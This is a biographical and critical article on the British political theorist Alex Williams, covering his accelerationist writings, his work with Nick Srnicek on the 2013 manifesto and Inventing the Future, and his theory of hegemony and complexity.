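# Alex Williams: career and writings of the political theorist who co-wrote the accelerationist manifesto

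## Education, academic posts and the ideas Williams started from

Alex Williams is a British political theorist who teaches at the University of East Anglia (UEA) in Norwich. Most readers know him for two works he wrote with the theorist Nick Srnicek, the "Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics" of 2013 and the book *Inventing the Future* of 2015. In both, they urged the left to take over the technology capitalism has produced and use it to get beyond capitalism. Since then Williams has written mainly about hegemony, the Marxist term for rule through leadership, alliances and consent as well as force.

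*Inventing the Future* has appeared in ten languages, according to King's College London, where Srnicek works. *The Many Faces of Hegemony*, Vincenzo Maria Di Mino's 2021 review of a later book by Williams, still identifies him by *Inventing the Future*. Williams has readers in the art world too. In *Speed Trials* (2015), a published conversation with Srnicek and Williams, the curator Mohammad Salemy called the manifesto a turning point in his research. Williams has also discussed music and hegemony with the musicians Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst in the journal *Glass Bead*.

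### The career in dates

Williams started his doctorate in 2011, he told UEA's politics blog, Eastminster, in the interview *Political Hegemony and Social Complexity Mechanisms of Power After Gramsci*. The blog's archive, Eastminster (2019), dates the interview to 12 August 2019. His supervisor was Jeremy Gilbert, a cultural theorist at the University of East London (UEL). Gilbert's curriculum vitae, the only source here for the thesis's title and year, lists it among the doctorates he supervised to completion as "Complexity and Hegemony", UEL, 2016.

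Gilbert was a good choice of supervisor because he already knew a lot about complexity and hegemony, the two subjects in Williams's thesis title. He had been publishing on what he called the complexity of the social since 2005, and one of the examiners of his own doctorate was Ernesto Laclau, who had reworked the theory of hegemony with Chantal Mouffe in the 1980s. Gilbert and Williams later wrote a book together.

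By 2019 Williams was a lecturer at the University of East Anglia (UEA). Eastminster introduced him that August as Lecturer in Politics. The author note to Williams (2019), *Political Hegemony and Social Complexity*, lists him in the School of Politics, Philosophy, Language and Communication Studies, while the university's catalogue entry for the book lists him in the School of Politics, Philosophy and Area Studies. His present title is Lecturer in Digital Media and Society, which UEA used in both March and July 2026. UEA's *Our Staff* lists him as "Alexander Williams", teaching modules on digital technology and society, including Digital Politics. He is working on a book about the theory of political interests and on a research project called "AI Ideologies".

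Neither these biographies nor Verso's page *Alex Williams* gives his earlier degrees, the year he joined UEA or any teaching post before it. For the years between his thesis and the summer of 2019, the sources record only publications. "Lecturer in Politics" and "Lecturer in Digital Media and Society" may be successive posts or two titles for the same post. The encyclopedia entry *Nick Srnicek* lists teaching at City University and the University of Westminster, but that was by Srnicek, his co-author, and no source attributes it to Williams.

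### Nick Land and the blogs of 2008

Williams began publishing on accelerationism before his academic career started. Accelerationists hold that people should push tendencies within capitalism, above all technology, further instead of resisting them. The idea goes back to *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari asked whether revolutionaries should withdraw from the world market or go further along with it and "accelerate the process". They thought capitalism breaks up inherited codes, taboos and loyalties, and called this deterritorialization. They also thought capitalism restores much of what it breaks up, and they advised care.

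Nick Land, a British philosopher who taught at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, abandoned this caution. Williams's *Escape Velocities* (2013), an essay for the art journal *e-flux*, summarizes Land's position. Land sees capitalism itself as the agent of history. Deregulation, privatization and the sale of everything will dissolve all social layers, he argues, and politics and morality, especially the left's, only get in the way. Eventually capital assembles a planetary machine intelligence, which can discard human beings as a drag on it. Williams thought this had made "a twisted kind of sense" in the 1990s, when communism had just collapsed, the internet was spreading and dance music sounded like the future. Land has restated his core claim, which leaves political movements with nothing to do, in *A Quick and Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*: "Capital revolutionizes itself more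 thoroughly than any extrinsic 'revolution' possibly could."

Williams came to this material as a blogger. On 19 October 2008, while governments were buying up failing banks, he posted *Xenoeconomics and Capital Unbound*. The surviving copy is signed only "Alex", but e-flux's *Notes on Blacceleration* attributes it to Williams and his blog, Splintering Bone Ashes.

Williams started from disappointment that the left had neither an organisation nor a new idea with which to use the anger many people felt towards finance after the crash. He proposed studying capitalism as something separate from people, like an alien form of life, instead of asking what it does for them or to them, hence the name "xenoeconomics". He took this approach from speculative realism, a philosophical movement of those years whose members wanted to think about reality outside its relation to human minds.

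Williams based his economic argument on credit. Marx traced value to human labour and regarded speculation built on credit as a kind of madness. Williams argued instead that finance creates value out of nothing. He thought a process should be judged by where it is going, so he considered credit the highest form of capital and labour only an early stage. He accepted that, on this view, the suffering of workers could no longer be the basis of the case against capitalism. He therefore proposed turning capitalism loose on the nation state, then on the corporations that would replace it, and finally on the ordinary idea of what a human being is. His maxim was "capitalism against the human", and he disclaimed any hope that markets would bring utopia.

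This is thin economics. Banks' ability to create credit does not show that credit creates value, and the crash Williams was writing about was a fairly good reason to doubt that it does. But the post drew a serious reply within a day from the critic Mark Fisher, who had belonged to Land's circle at Warwick and blogged as k-punk. In *Nihilism without negativity* (2008), Fisher called the position "something like a left Landianism" and raised three difficulties. First, capitalism consists in a tension between dissolving things and holding them back, so an unrestrained capitalism may be only a fantasy. Second, using capitalism against the state looks very like neoliberalism, the political order, dominant since about 1980, that uses the state to extend markets. Third, it was unclear who would carry out the project. Land needed nobody, since he thought capital did everything, but Williams wanted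 people to help capital become something else. Fisher wrote that the theory was a parlour game unless some group was willing and able to help.

Eight days later, after two more posts from Williams, Fisher pressed the last point. Williams had offered an inverted image of the attacks of 11 September 2001, with the contents of the financial towers flung into the human world. Fisher asked who the pilot was. In k-punk's *Spectres Of Accelerationism* (2008), he suspected that a left version of Land might be "an impossible confection", because Land's position depended entirely on human action being useless. Much of Williams's later writing can be read as an attempt to answer Fisher's question about the pilot.

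### Noys's word and the break with Land

The theorist Benjamin Noys is usually credited with coining "accelerationism". In *The Persistence of the Negative* (2010) he used the term to criticise Deleuze and Guattari, Jean-François Lyotard and Jean Baudrillard, all French writers of the 1970s. Marx had written that the real barrier to capitalist production is capital itself. In a passage Williams quotes, Noys says these writers replied that we must "crash through this barrier by turning capitalism against itself". Noys summed up their attitude as "the worse the better".

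The essay *A Marxist heresy?*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, treats Noys's 2010 book as the first use of the name, but the word itself is older. Fisher was writing about "accelerationism" in October 2008, and quoted another blogger who had applied the word to Lyotard. Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast* (2023) traces the coinage to arguments among bloggers, which fits the dates better. Noys may well have been the first of those bloggers to use it, but most later writers found the term in his book.

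The meaning of "accelerationism" has since changed. In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) defines it as a movement that embraces technology and abstract thinking "to punch through to a postcapitalist future". This definition omits the earlier idea that the worse things get, the better. Much of the change is due to Williams and Srnicek, who adopted a critic's label for their own programme. According to a case study on Noys in the 2021 REF, Britain's periodic audit of university research, the left's claim to the word dates from Williams and Srnicek's manifesto, and Noys wrote a second book, *Malign Velocities* (2014), to oppose its use as a positive term. Land saw the manifesto as an attempt to separate an anti-capitalist accelerationism from a pro-capitalist one, but thought it had done better at reviving the subject.

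A symposium took place at Goldsmiths, in London, on 14 September 2010, between the blog posts and the manifesto. Xenogothic (2021) names Williams, Srnicek, Fisher, Noys, Alex Andrews and the philosopher Ray Brassier as speakers. Brassier, who had co-edited Land's writings, argued there that before asking whether an accelerationist politics is feasible, one must ask whether the programme is intelligible on its own terms.

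Williams had taken that advice by June 2013, when *Escape Velocities* appeared. The essay is largely a case against Land, beginning with politics. Williams now argued that capital left to itself does not produce the new. Thatcher and Reagan had deregulated the economy while preaching Victorian family values. In 2013, he argued, the best anyone could expect from the system was "marginally improved consumer gadgetry". He restored the half of Deleuze and Guattari's theory that Land had dropped, and came close to what Fisher had told him five years before.

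Williams also criticised Land's view of freedom. He argued that Land confuses speed with acceleration. Speed means going faster under fixed rules, in this case the rule that capital must accumulate for its own sake, while acceleration would mean being able to change the rules. Land cares only about negative freedom, meaning capital's freedom from human interference. Williams wanted positive freedom, which he explained, in Kantian terms that he credited to Brassier, as acting on rules that reason gives us rather than on impulse.

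He borrowed from Brassier again for the charge that Land cannot tell thinking from being. If a thought is only one more event in the general flow of things, it is hard to see how any thought could be true or justified. Land's own theory then works as a stimulant, with little beyond its prose to recommend it. (Williams admired the prose.)

His technical objection is weaker. Following Reza Negarestani and Giuseppe Longo, he argued that Land's runaway growth depends on digital computation, which works in separate steps and rounds off what it measures. Natural processes are continuous, and in complex systems the tiny differences lost to rounding can become enormous. This is a sound reason to distrust long-range computer forecasts, but it is much less clear why it should stop an economy's technology from driving further growth.

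Williams nearly reversed his view of institutions between 2008 and 2013. In 2008 he wanted capitalism to dissolve them, but in 2013 he wanted the left to take over the existing systems of finance, production and logistics and use them for collective ends, an aim he called "sociotechnical hegemony". He remained impatient with a nostalgic left. He also kept his inhumanism, though he now associated it with reason rather than capital.

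People came to call this position left accelerationism. It differs from effective accelerationism, a 2020s movement whose members want unrestricted technological progress, especially in artificial intelligence, and mostly trust free markets to deliver it. Left accelerationism also has nothing to do with the far-right militants who use the word "accelerationism" for racial violence, which they hope will make society collapse and make a white state possible.

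### Gramsci's question

Williams was two years into his doctorate when he wrote about sociotechnical hegemony. In the Eastminster interview, he outlined the history of the concept of hegemony. The ancient Greeks used the word for the rule of one state over another. Lenin used it with a strategic problem in mind. Tsarist Russia was too undeveloped to have the mass working class that Marx seemed to predict, so the workers could come to power only by leading other groups.

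Antonio Gramsci was an Italian communist who did his most important writing in Mussolini's prisons. He asked why voters in richer democracies do not get rid of capitalism when, as Marxists see it, the system exploits most of the population.

His answer was leadership. A ruling group lasts by building alliances, giving its allies some of what they want and getting its own picture of the world accepted as common sense, and it keeps force in reserve for when these fail. Consent in this sense need not be enthusiastic, since people may go along with an order because it gives them something or because they cannot picture another. Williams pointed out that the idea is useful to both sides, since it explains how an existing power holds on and what its opponents would have to do to replace it.

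It is easy to see why Gramsci appealed to Williams, whom Fisher had asked to name his pilot. Gramsci thought that a group strong enough to change society had to be put together, not found ready-made. Williams gave Eastminster a different account, saying he came to hegemony by wondering how any form of rule can last in societies so varied and so quick to change. The two explanations are compatible, and he followed the second in his thesis.

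### Main publications from 2013

- **2013:** "#Accelerate: Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics", with Nick Srnicek.
- **2013:** "On Cunning Automata", with Nick Srnicek, an essay on financial acceleration in the journal *Collapse*, volume 8.
- **June 2013:** "Escape Velocities", *e-flux*, issue 46.
- **2015:** *Inventing the Future: Postcapitalism and a World Without Work*, with Nick Srnicek (Verso).
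- **Autumn 2015:** "Speed Trials", a conversation with Mohammad Salemy and Nick Srnicek, *Fillip* 20.
- **2016:** "Complexity and Hegemony", doctoral thesis, University of East London.
- **2019:** *Political Hegemony and Social Complexity: Mechanisms of Power After Gramsci* (Palgrave Macmillan). The e-book came out on 30 May and the hardback on 13 June; the copyright line has 2020, and some reviewers use that year.
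- **2022:** *Hegemony Now: How Big Tech and Wall Street Won the World*, with Jeremy Gilbert (Verso).

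## The manifesto and Inventing the Future, written with Nick Srnicek

While Williams was working on complexity and hegemony in east London, Nick Srnicek was finishing a doctorate on a related subject at the London School of Economics. In *Representing complexity*, Srnicek (2013) asked how actors in world politics understand systems too complicated for anyone to grasp unaided. He argued that they use "representational technologies", tools that make such systems readable and so allow people to act on them. He concluded that these tools were expanding power in new ways. He also defended a moderate technological determinism, in which technology is a platform that shapes what people can do politically and what they can invent next. He had already shown an interest in complexity in an earlier thesis on Gilles Deleuze, *Assemblage Theory, Complexity and Contentious Politics* (2007).

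Both men had blogged about speculative realism, and both lost patience with the left after the crash of 2008. Williams told Salemy and colleagues that he went to a 2009 London conference, The Idea of Communism, "with great anticipation". He heard famous thinkers discuss interesting ideas, but none had a strategy for using what looked like capitalism's worst crisis in seventy years. Srnicek had been through student occupations and Occupy London. He understood why people found them enthralling, but wanted to know why so much mobilisation had changed nothing.

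### The manifesto of May 2013

*#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013) appeared on the website Critical Legal Thinking on 14 May. It consists of short numbered paragraphs in three parts and starts with climate breakdown, which Williams and Srnicek rank above resource shortages, austerity and automation as a threat to humanity. They argue that politics has produced no ideas on the scale of these problems. Neoliberalism came through the financial crisis stronger, and they partly blame the left. Its parties want to revive Keynesian economics although the conditions for the post-war boom have gone. Its unions can at best lessen the harm, and its newer movements spend their energy on internal democracy and local projects. Williams and Srnicek don't want the old factory economy back either. It gave men security in return for "a lifetime of stultifying boredom", and it depended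 on colonies, racism and the subordination of women.

The second part distinguishes acceleration from speed, as Williams did again in "Escape Velocities", and describes acceleration as "navigational", a process of experiment and discovery. It argues that capitalism has stopped accelerating in this sense, since companies fight over patents and working hours have not fallen to the three a day that John Maynard Keynes forecast in 1930. Williams and Srnicek disagree with Nick Land, calling neoliberalism a contingent way of putting off an economic crisis that began in the 1970s, but they still name him alongside Marx as a model accelerationist.

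If capitalism is holding technology back, the left has a reason to take the technology over. Williams and Srnicek call the existing infrastructure "a springboard to launch towards post-capitalism". They focus on platforms, by which they mean the systems of production, finance, logistics and consumption that set the limits of what people can do. Today's platforms favour capitalist relations, but Williams and Srnicek think people can redesign them. They also bet that existing technologies have unused capacities that would matter in a different economy, though they offer no example of a financial or logistics network that anyone has repurposed.

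Williams and Srnicek cite earlier experiments in economic planning as precedents. Soviet economists tried cybernetics and linear programming in the 1950s and 1960s, and Salvador Allende's government in Chile built Project Cybersyn, which connected factories by telex to a mainframe computer and a control room. Neither succeeded, which Williams and Srnicek attribute to the political and technical constraints of the time. That explanation is fair for Chile, where a coup overthrew the government in 1973, but the Soviet failure needs more explanation because Soviet planners had state support for much longer.

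Williams and Srnicek argue that planning requires both a map of the present economy and a picture of the next one, so the left must learn network analysis, big data and economic modelling. This argument recalls Srnicek's doctoral research. The paragraphs on organisation are more provocative. Williams and Srnicek reject loyalty to any tactic for its own sake, because opponents learn to counter every tactic, and they think secrecy and exclusion are sometimes justified. They define democracy by its goal, "collective self-mastery", and say it cannot be reduced to voting or assemblies. They want a central authority under collective control to work alongside looser networks, in "an ecology of organisations", but do not explain how people would overcome the difficulty of keeping control of that authority.

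In the manifesto, Williams and Srnicek set three medium-term goals: an intellectual infrastructure for the left, popular control of the media, and a new form of class power that joins people in scattered and insecure jobs. They add that all of this needs money, whether from governments, unions, think tanks or rich individuals. By autumn 2015, according to Salemy and colleagues, the manifesto had at least fifteen translations.

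### What Williams added alone

"Escape Velocities", the essay in which Williams settled his position on Land, came out a month later. It set the manifesto's political accelerationism alongside other kinds. Epistemic accelerationism, which Williams found in the philosophers Ray Brassier and Reza Negarestani, aims to extend what reason can grasp. Adherents of cosmist accelerationism regard leaving the Earth as the fullest expression of freedom.

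Because he was writing for an art journal, he also suggested that artists and designers could help the project by making images of the future strong enough to help bring it about. Land's circle had called such self-fulfilling stories "hyperstition", and Williams later gave financial markets as an everyday example, since an asset's price depends on what traders believe other traders believe. Designers could also build the screens and control rooms that people use to work with large amounts of data.

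Williams's most useful idea is the old Greek one of *mêtis*, or cunning skill, the kind a craftsman uses when he adjusts to the material as he goes. He thought complex systems call for it because a model can show the likely results of an action, but people find out how strong each feedback is only by acting. The manifesto makes this point briefly, in the same paragraph as a demand for "maximal mastery" over society and its environment. The two ideas are hard to reconcile, and *mêtis* is the one that fits what Williams and Srnicek believed about complexity.

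### Folk politics

*Inventing the Future* expanded the manifesto into a book in 2015 but left out the label "accelerationism". Srnicek told the Guardian in 2017 that the term had become too popularised, and that he and Williams did not want everything to go faster anyway. He pointed out that arguing for a shorter working week means arguing for slower lives. The book still uses some of the old vocabulary, as when Srnicek and Williams (2015) say they want the left to see automation "enthusiastically accelerated".

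The manifesto had contrasted accelerationism with "a folk politics of localism, direct action, and relentless horizontalism", horizontalism being the preference for organising without leaders. Inventing the Future makes folk politics its main diagnosis, defining it as a political common sense that has fallen out of step with how power works. The name comes partly from "folk psychology", the philosophers' term for everyday ideas about the mind, which may be wrong, and partly from "folk" in the sense of small-scale, authentic and traditional. Its unifying feature is a preference for immediacy, as when people favour an occupation over a long campaign, a local currency over a national policy, or personal experience over an analysis of structures.

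Srnicek and Williams find this understandable. Nobody can see or touch the global economy, and its parts interact in ways no one can work out from the parts alone. Folk politics reduces the problem to a scale people can think about. Srnicek and Williams would rather expand people's capacity to think about it, with better models, technology and institutions.

One of their examples is a protest at the Summit of the Americas in April 2001. Thousands of people marched to a fence protecting 34 heads of state, who were negotiating a trade deal. Activists cut the supports, pulled the fence down, and for a moment had a clear path to the convention centre. Most of them climbed onto the fallen fence and stayed there. Srnicek and Williams think this shows how far protest had become a ritual, in which the marchers had a part but no plan for what to do if they won. The story rests on one participant's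 account, though, and ordinary caution would explain the crowd's behaviour almost as well.

Some readers took the concept of folk politics as an attack on anarchists and local campaigners. Srnicek and Williams replied in *Reinventing the Future* (2015), the last post in an online symposium on the book at The Disorder of Things. They suggested that "the politics of immediacy" might have been a better name, and described such politics as "necessary but insufficient". They accepted that a campaign to save one hospital can be purely local, but objected to expecting such campaigns to add up to the end of capitalism. They also exempted the Black Panthers, whose free food and health programmes were local but belonged to a plan for revolution.

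This makes the idea fairer but also harder to test. The Panthers did not overthrow capitalism either, so a movement's failure cannot by itself show that immediacy was to blame. *Inventing the Future* considers the main rival explanation, repression by states and employers, and answers that workers in the late nineteenth century faced lethal violence and still won lasting gains. This suggests that repression is not the full explanation, but it does not show that immediacy explains the rest.

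### Learning from the neoliberals

Srnicek and Williams looked to their neoliberal opponents for a model of long-term strategy. Free-market intellectuals founded the Mont Pelerin Society in 1947, when governments mostly ignored them. Over the next decades they and their allies built a network of think tanks and placed their ideas with journalists and politicians. When the post-war monetary system collapsed and oil prices jumped in the 1970s, governments were looking for new policies, and the neoliberals had some ready.

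Inventing the Future repeats the manifesto's call for a left-wing equivalent of the Mont Pelerin Society. The call annoyed people, as Williams and Srnicek intended. In their reply on The Disorder of Things, they said they wanted to borrow the society's long view, its methods of expanding across the world and its ability to hold together groups with different interests. They rejected its elitism, and with it the charge that they wanted a vanguard. They mentioned the left's "lack of similar resources" only in passing, as one of the differences a new version would have to allow for, though it may be the decisive one. The manifesto's paragraph on funding suggests that they thought so too in 2013.

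### Four demands that depend on one another

Srnicek and Williams set out their programme in the book's sixth chapter: full automation, a shorter working week, a universal basic income and a weaker work ethic. They call these demands "non-reformist reforms", meaning that they build on existing trends, push the limits of what capitalism can concede and leave the left better placed for later struggles. They aim for a post-work society, in which people no longer depend on paid work for their living. They do not claim that this society would already be postcapitalist, since markets and private property would remain.

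*Inventing the Future* demands full automation, meaning that machines should do as much of the necessary work as possible. Employers buy machines only when people cost more, so this will not happen by itself. By the book's figures, fewer than one in ten of the American companies that could benefit from industrial robots had installed any. Demanding automation therefore also means demanding higher wages, including in poor countries, where cheap labour discourages automation most.

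Automation alone would put people out of work. The second demand, a three-day weekend with no loss of pay, is meant to share out the work that remains. It also makes labour scarcer, so that workers can bargain for more.

But free time is not much use to someone who cannot pay the rent, so Srnicek and Williams also demand a basic income, with three conditions. It must be enough to live on, or it becomes a subsidy to employers who pay badly. It must go to everyone, without a means test. And it must come on top of the welfare state, because a payment that replaced public services would turn them into markets. People who could afford to refuse bad jobs would push up the wages for those jobs, giving employers a reason to automate them, which would support the first demand, full automation.

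The work ethic matters because it can block the other three demands. Presidents Nixon and Carter both tried to pass a form of basic income in the 1970s. Srnicek and Williams attribute the failure mainly to accepted ideas about work. Low-paid workers who stood to gain opposed the plan because they feared looking like welfare claimants, and racism made the stigma worse. Srnicek and Williams contrast this attachment to work with a survey finding that only 13 per cent of people worldwide find their jobs engaging.

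The four demands fit together well in theory, but funding is a weak point. Srnicek and Williams say that most research finds a basic income fairly easy to pay for through taxes on wealth and carbon, military cuts and action against tax evasion. This claim is hard to check because they leave the amount to be settled country by country. The plan also relies on workers winning higher wages and so bringing on automation, yet a strike has little force in a workplace that no longer needs them. In the last chapter, they address this problem by looking for new places where disruption would be effective.

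*Inventing the Future* puts the share of existing jobs that machines could take over at between 47 and 80 per cent. The lower figure comes from *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, and the upper one from Stuart Elliott's article "Anticipating a Luddite Revival" (2014). Srnicek and Williams treated the range as "the outer limit of a political project against work" rather than a forecast. They knew that productivity growth had slowed, when a wave of automation would be expected to raise it. They blamed low wages and the five to fifteen years that new technology takes to show up in the statistics.

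By late 2026 AI was doing a good deal of the flexible mental work, such as programming, that *Inventing the Future* had predicted machines would be unable to do for two decades. The estimate now looks less extravagant than it did in 2015, though a machine that can do part of a job cannot always replace the worker.

### The critics

David Cunningham made the sharpest objection to the manifesto's central distinction in *A Marxist heresy?*, his 2015 essay for *Radical Philosophy*. He argued that Williams and Srnicek confused speeding up with steering when they called acceleration "navigational". Their real aim, he said, was to repurpose technology, an aim with a long socialist history and no special connection with acceleration. He quoted the artist Patricia Reed, who proposed the more accurate label "#redesigninfrastructureinstitutionstechnologyideologytowardsotherends". Cunningham was right,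 and Srnicek came close to agreeing with him when he later explained why he had dropped the word.

The Italian theorist Franco Berardi, known as Bifo, rejects acceleration. *Critique of Accelerationism* (2016) contrasts his position with the manifesto. Berardi thinks acceleration only adds to the power of capital, and he recommends ironic detachment, the cultivation of the senses and a kind of therapy. Williams and Srnicek agree with him if acceleration means more speed, which is why they distinguish the two. They disagree with him about whether political action can still build a different future. In a note to *Inventing the Future*, they list Berardi's *After the Future* first among examples of the view that the future is over.

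In *Malign Velocities*, as *A Marxist heresy?* reports, Benjamin Noys criticised the wish to break through the barriers that capital sets itself. He argued that capitalism depends on meeting and overcoming such barriers, so the system itself produces the urge to break through them. This is a strong argument against Land and the French writers of the 1970s. It is weaker against Williams and Srnicek, who want to change what the system is for. Noys's other point applies better to them. The new accelerationists could not bring themselves to endorse high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, even though it is about as fast as capitalism gets.

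Noys and Cunningham both noticed nostalgia in a movement focused on the future. In the manifesto, Williams and Srnicek admire Soviet cyberneticians, Allende's engineers and the space programmes of the mid-twentieth century. Williams told Salemy and colleagues that he wanted only a partial return to modernity, one that took account of postcolonial criticism. He and Srnicek saw the Haitian Revolution and decolonisation as part of modern history, which broadens their account of modernity, though the manifesto mentions neither.

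Cunningham also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate technology from capitalism, because capitalists have shaped it from the start. In the same conversation, Williams called technology under capitalism both a means of oppression and "our life-support system", and Srnicek said that people can "sometimes" repurpose it. This is much more cautious than the manifesto's claim that capitalism's platforms "can and will be reprogrammed".

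Williams replied to the common complaint that he and Srnicek were technocrats by saying that technocracy means leaving experts to fine-tune a system whose basic assumptions nobody may question, and he wanted those assumptions questioned. Srnicek added that deferring to experts about facts doesn't require being ruled by them. He admitted that experts had become something like a ruling class in the Soviet Union and China, and said a left government would need "a variety of mechanisms" to prevent this, but he didn't name any.

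The objection Williams had heard longest was about agency. Cunningham complained that the manifesto called for a new Prometheus without saying who it would be. Mark Fisher had raised the same question in 2008, when he asked about the pilot. Inventing the Future answers that its demands will themselves build a movement. A basic income would help the employed, the unemployed, migrants, students and disabled people, which would give them a common interest. But people who would gain from a policy do not always fight for it, as the book's own account of the American working poor shows.

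The media theorist McKenzie Wark, in *Critique of the Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics*, praised the manifesto for reaching climate change by the second paragraph, but thought it showed only a partial grasp of the present and called it in some ways "a rather old-fashioned text". Srnicek and Williams admitted in their reply on The Disorder of Things that *Inventing the Future* had not treated ecology in nearly enough depth. They had discussed a chapter on it for almost a year but left it out. They still thought a post-work politics could reconcile environmentalists with trade unionists, since people whose income did not depend on a job would have less need of economic growth.

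In that reply, Srnicek and Williams also gave their frankest account of how the project could go wrong. A post-work society might be confined to rich countries that closed their borders and kept using cheap labour abroad. It might run on fossil fuels, or free men from their jobs while women still did the housework. They thought capitalism was already heading towards some mixture of these. They conceded that their strategy covered only the Western countries they knew, and defended this by saying that two white men should not be telling the rest of the world what to do.

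### Joint work after the book

The reply appeared on 11 November 2015. Srnicek and Williams also wrote about Labour and work for the *New Statesman*, and in 2020 the director Isiah Medina released a film based on *Inventing the Future*. They wrote their later books with other people. Srnicek was already working with the theorist Helen Hester on *After Work*, about automation, housework and care, a subject the earlier book had covered in a few pages. Williams returned to the subject of hegemony, first alone and then with Jeremy Gilbert.

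## The doctoral thesis and the 2019 book on hegemony and complexity

Williams's thesis came to centre on how the same form of rule can hold for decades in modern capitalist societies, even though they are varied and change quickly. He put the question to Eastminster as "How can complexity be ruled?"

The project he started in 2011 was broader. He wanted to know how complexity, abstraction and scale distort people's understanding of politics. He thought most people picture politics as an election or a campaign at the local or national level, and so misread how it works at much larger scales. That part of the research became the critique of folk politics in the opening chapters of *Inventing the Future*, and the thesis narrowed to power.

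The thesis became the book *Political Hegemony and Social Complexity* in 2019. UEA told the REF audit that Williams had spent eight years on the 252-page book, and proposed that it count double. The publisher bills it as the first to bring complexity theory and hegemony together. It may be the first book to do so, but David Kreps had already connected the two in a 2015 chapter, *The complexity of social systems*, where he asked whether the small everyday power relations that Michel Foucault described could add up to the central power that Gramsci described.

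Williams's version is more pointedly political. In *Theorising Complex Hegemony*, the book's eighth chapter, he asks how fairly small elites can still rule very large and highly complex societies.

### Four ideas from complexity theory

Complexity theory, which came out of the natural sciences, is the study of systems whose large-scale order arises from many interacting parts. Williams builds his account of hegemony on four of its ideas.

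Emergence occurs when a system has properties that its parts lack individually. For example, a traffic jam can move backwards along a motorway while every car in it moves forwards. In his 2019 article *Strategy Without a Strategiser*, Williams calls hegemony a case of "weak emergence". He means that one could in principle trace it back to people's actions and surroundings, although the overall pattern also has effects of its own.

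This is how he reads Gramsci's "balance of forces", the overall advantage that results from competing pressures in a society. Everyone has to act within this balance, which nobody decides. Schools, newspapers and trade unions affect it more than most institutions do, so a party can win the state without winning hegemony.

Self-organisation means that the parts of a system arrange themselves without direction. Williams drew on thinkers from opposite ends of politics for this idea, as Di Mino explains in his review. Friedrich Hayek, the free-market economist, saw self-organisation in markets, while the anarchists Peter Kropotkin and Murray Bookchin saw it in voluntary cooperation. The closest idea in Gramsci is common sense, the assumptions people use to understand their place in the world. People who share these assumptions can work towards the same goals without orders.

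Williams thinks hegemony is metastable, meaning that it withstands small disturbances but a big enough one tips it into a different state. Water chilled below freezing point, for instance, can remain liquid until someone taps the bottle. This fits what Gramsci called a historic bloc, in which the economy, the state, culture and technology reinforce one another. The bloc keeps changing, but in a steady direction. Neoliberalism, for example, has had liberal and conservative versions, and a British and American form as well as a more rule-bound continental one, but all of them use the state to extend markets.

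Williams thinks human action matters most at the tipping points. In a passage Di Mino quotes, he writes that even then, analysis may show "which options likely lie ahead, but not which precise ones will occur".

The concept of generative entrenchment comes from the philosopher William Wimsatt. Something is generatively entrenched when it has helped to produce many other things that now depend on it. Williams gave the example of Microsoft Windows in *Control Societies and Platform Logic* (2015), an essay he published while still at UEL. Developers wrote programs for Windows, the programs attracted users, and the users attracted more developers, so every new program made Windows harder to abandon.

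Cars, which might never have caught on, followed the same pattern. They began as luxuries for the rich, then made sprawling suburbs possible, and people who live in those suburbs now need a car. Gramsci has no exact equivalent for this process, though Williams noted a similarity between platforms and Gramsci's idea of power.

### Leading by changing the surroundings

Williams's theory centres on the idea that a group can lead by changing the conditions under which other people organise. If society largely organises itself, no group can lead it by giving everyone instructions.

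He takes history lessons as an example. Pupils who learn that Britain exploited its colonies will probably hear later arguments about nationalism or foreign policy differently from pupils who don't, even though no one has told them how to vote. Public debate works in a similar way. At any time, people can voice a limited range of opinions, often called the Overton window, without looking like cranks. Media ownership laws, the class backgrounds of the people who get the top jobs and the technology that spreads the news all affect that range. Anyone can speak outside it, but they risk their credibility. Hegemony, on this account, often works by making some actions harder and others easier, without forbidding anything.

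That puts much of this power between consent and force. Williams concedes that such power has a "manipulative character", because it shapes people before they can agree to anything.

The idea could easily become too broad. Town planners and advertisers also change people's surroundings, but few of them rule. Williams guards against this by requiring that the many separate changes together move society as a whole in a direction that suits the leading group. This test is reasonable for an order that has lasted forty years, but much harder to apply to one that is just beginning.

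### The quarrel with Laclau and Mouffe

Williams thought two groups of theorists had damaged the concept of hegemony. The better known were Ernesto Laclau and Chantal Mouffe, whose *Hegemony and Socialist Strategy* came out in 1985. They saw that feminism and the American civil rights movement were not simply class movements, and concluded that no class was destined to lead. In their view, a movement has to build its own "people" by linking different demands under a shared name or slogan. *The Post-Marxist Gramsci* describes the result as a principle of how any society sets the limits of its political contests, whereas Gramsci's theory was about class politics under capitalism.

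Williams agreed with them about the new movements but objected that they modelled society on language, and so treated winning power as rearranging meanings. He told Eastminster that this approach was excellent for explaining symbols and rhetoric but "next to useless" for infrastructure, economics and technology.

This is a little unfair. Laclau and Mouffe always said that "discourse" covered practices as well as words, and gave the example of a bricklayer who asks for a brick and then lays it. But saying that a brick belongs to a discourse doesn't explain why a wall is hard to knock down. Williams wanted a theory that would, and on this point his argument was stronger.

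He also objected to writers, many of them anarchists, who had declared since the 2000s that hegemony was out of date. He said they had usually reached this conclusion by "radically misreading" it. Richard Day's *Gramsci Is Dead* (2005) and Jon Beasley-Murray's *Posthegemony* (2010), both of which he cites, are examples. Day wanted movements to build alternatives without trying to lead society. Beasley-Murray argued that habit and feeling keep people in line, and that ideology plays a much smaller part than Gramsci's followers suppose.

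Beasley-Murray's point is more than a misreading, and Williams eventually conceded a fair amount of it. When he explained how neoliberalism survived, he argued that a good deal of power does not depend on what anyone believes.

### Why neoliberalism outlived 2008

The neoliberal order was still in place ten years after the financial crisis of 2007–8, which should have ended it. Governments that had praised markets for decades had to rescue the banks, and neoliberal policies had never been popular. Williams cites a study by the sociologists Michael Levien and Marcel Paret, who found in international surveys that support for these policies was already falling between 1991 and 2001.

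Damien Cahill's explanation stressed how firmly neoliberal rules had become embedded in institutions, while Philip Mirowski's stressed the network of think tanks and intellectuals that defended them. Williams thought his theory could accommodate both, since an active network and institutions that are hard to remove can support each other.

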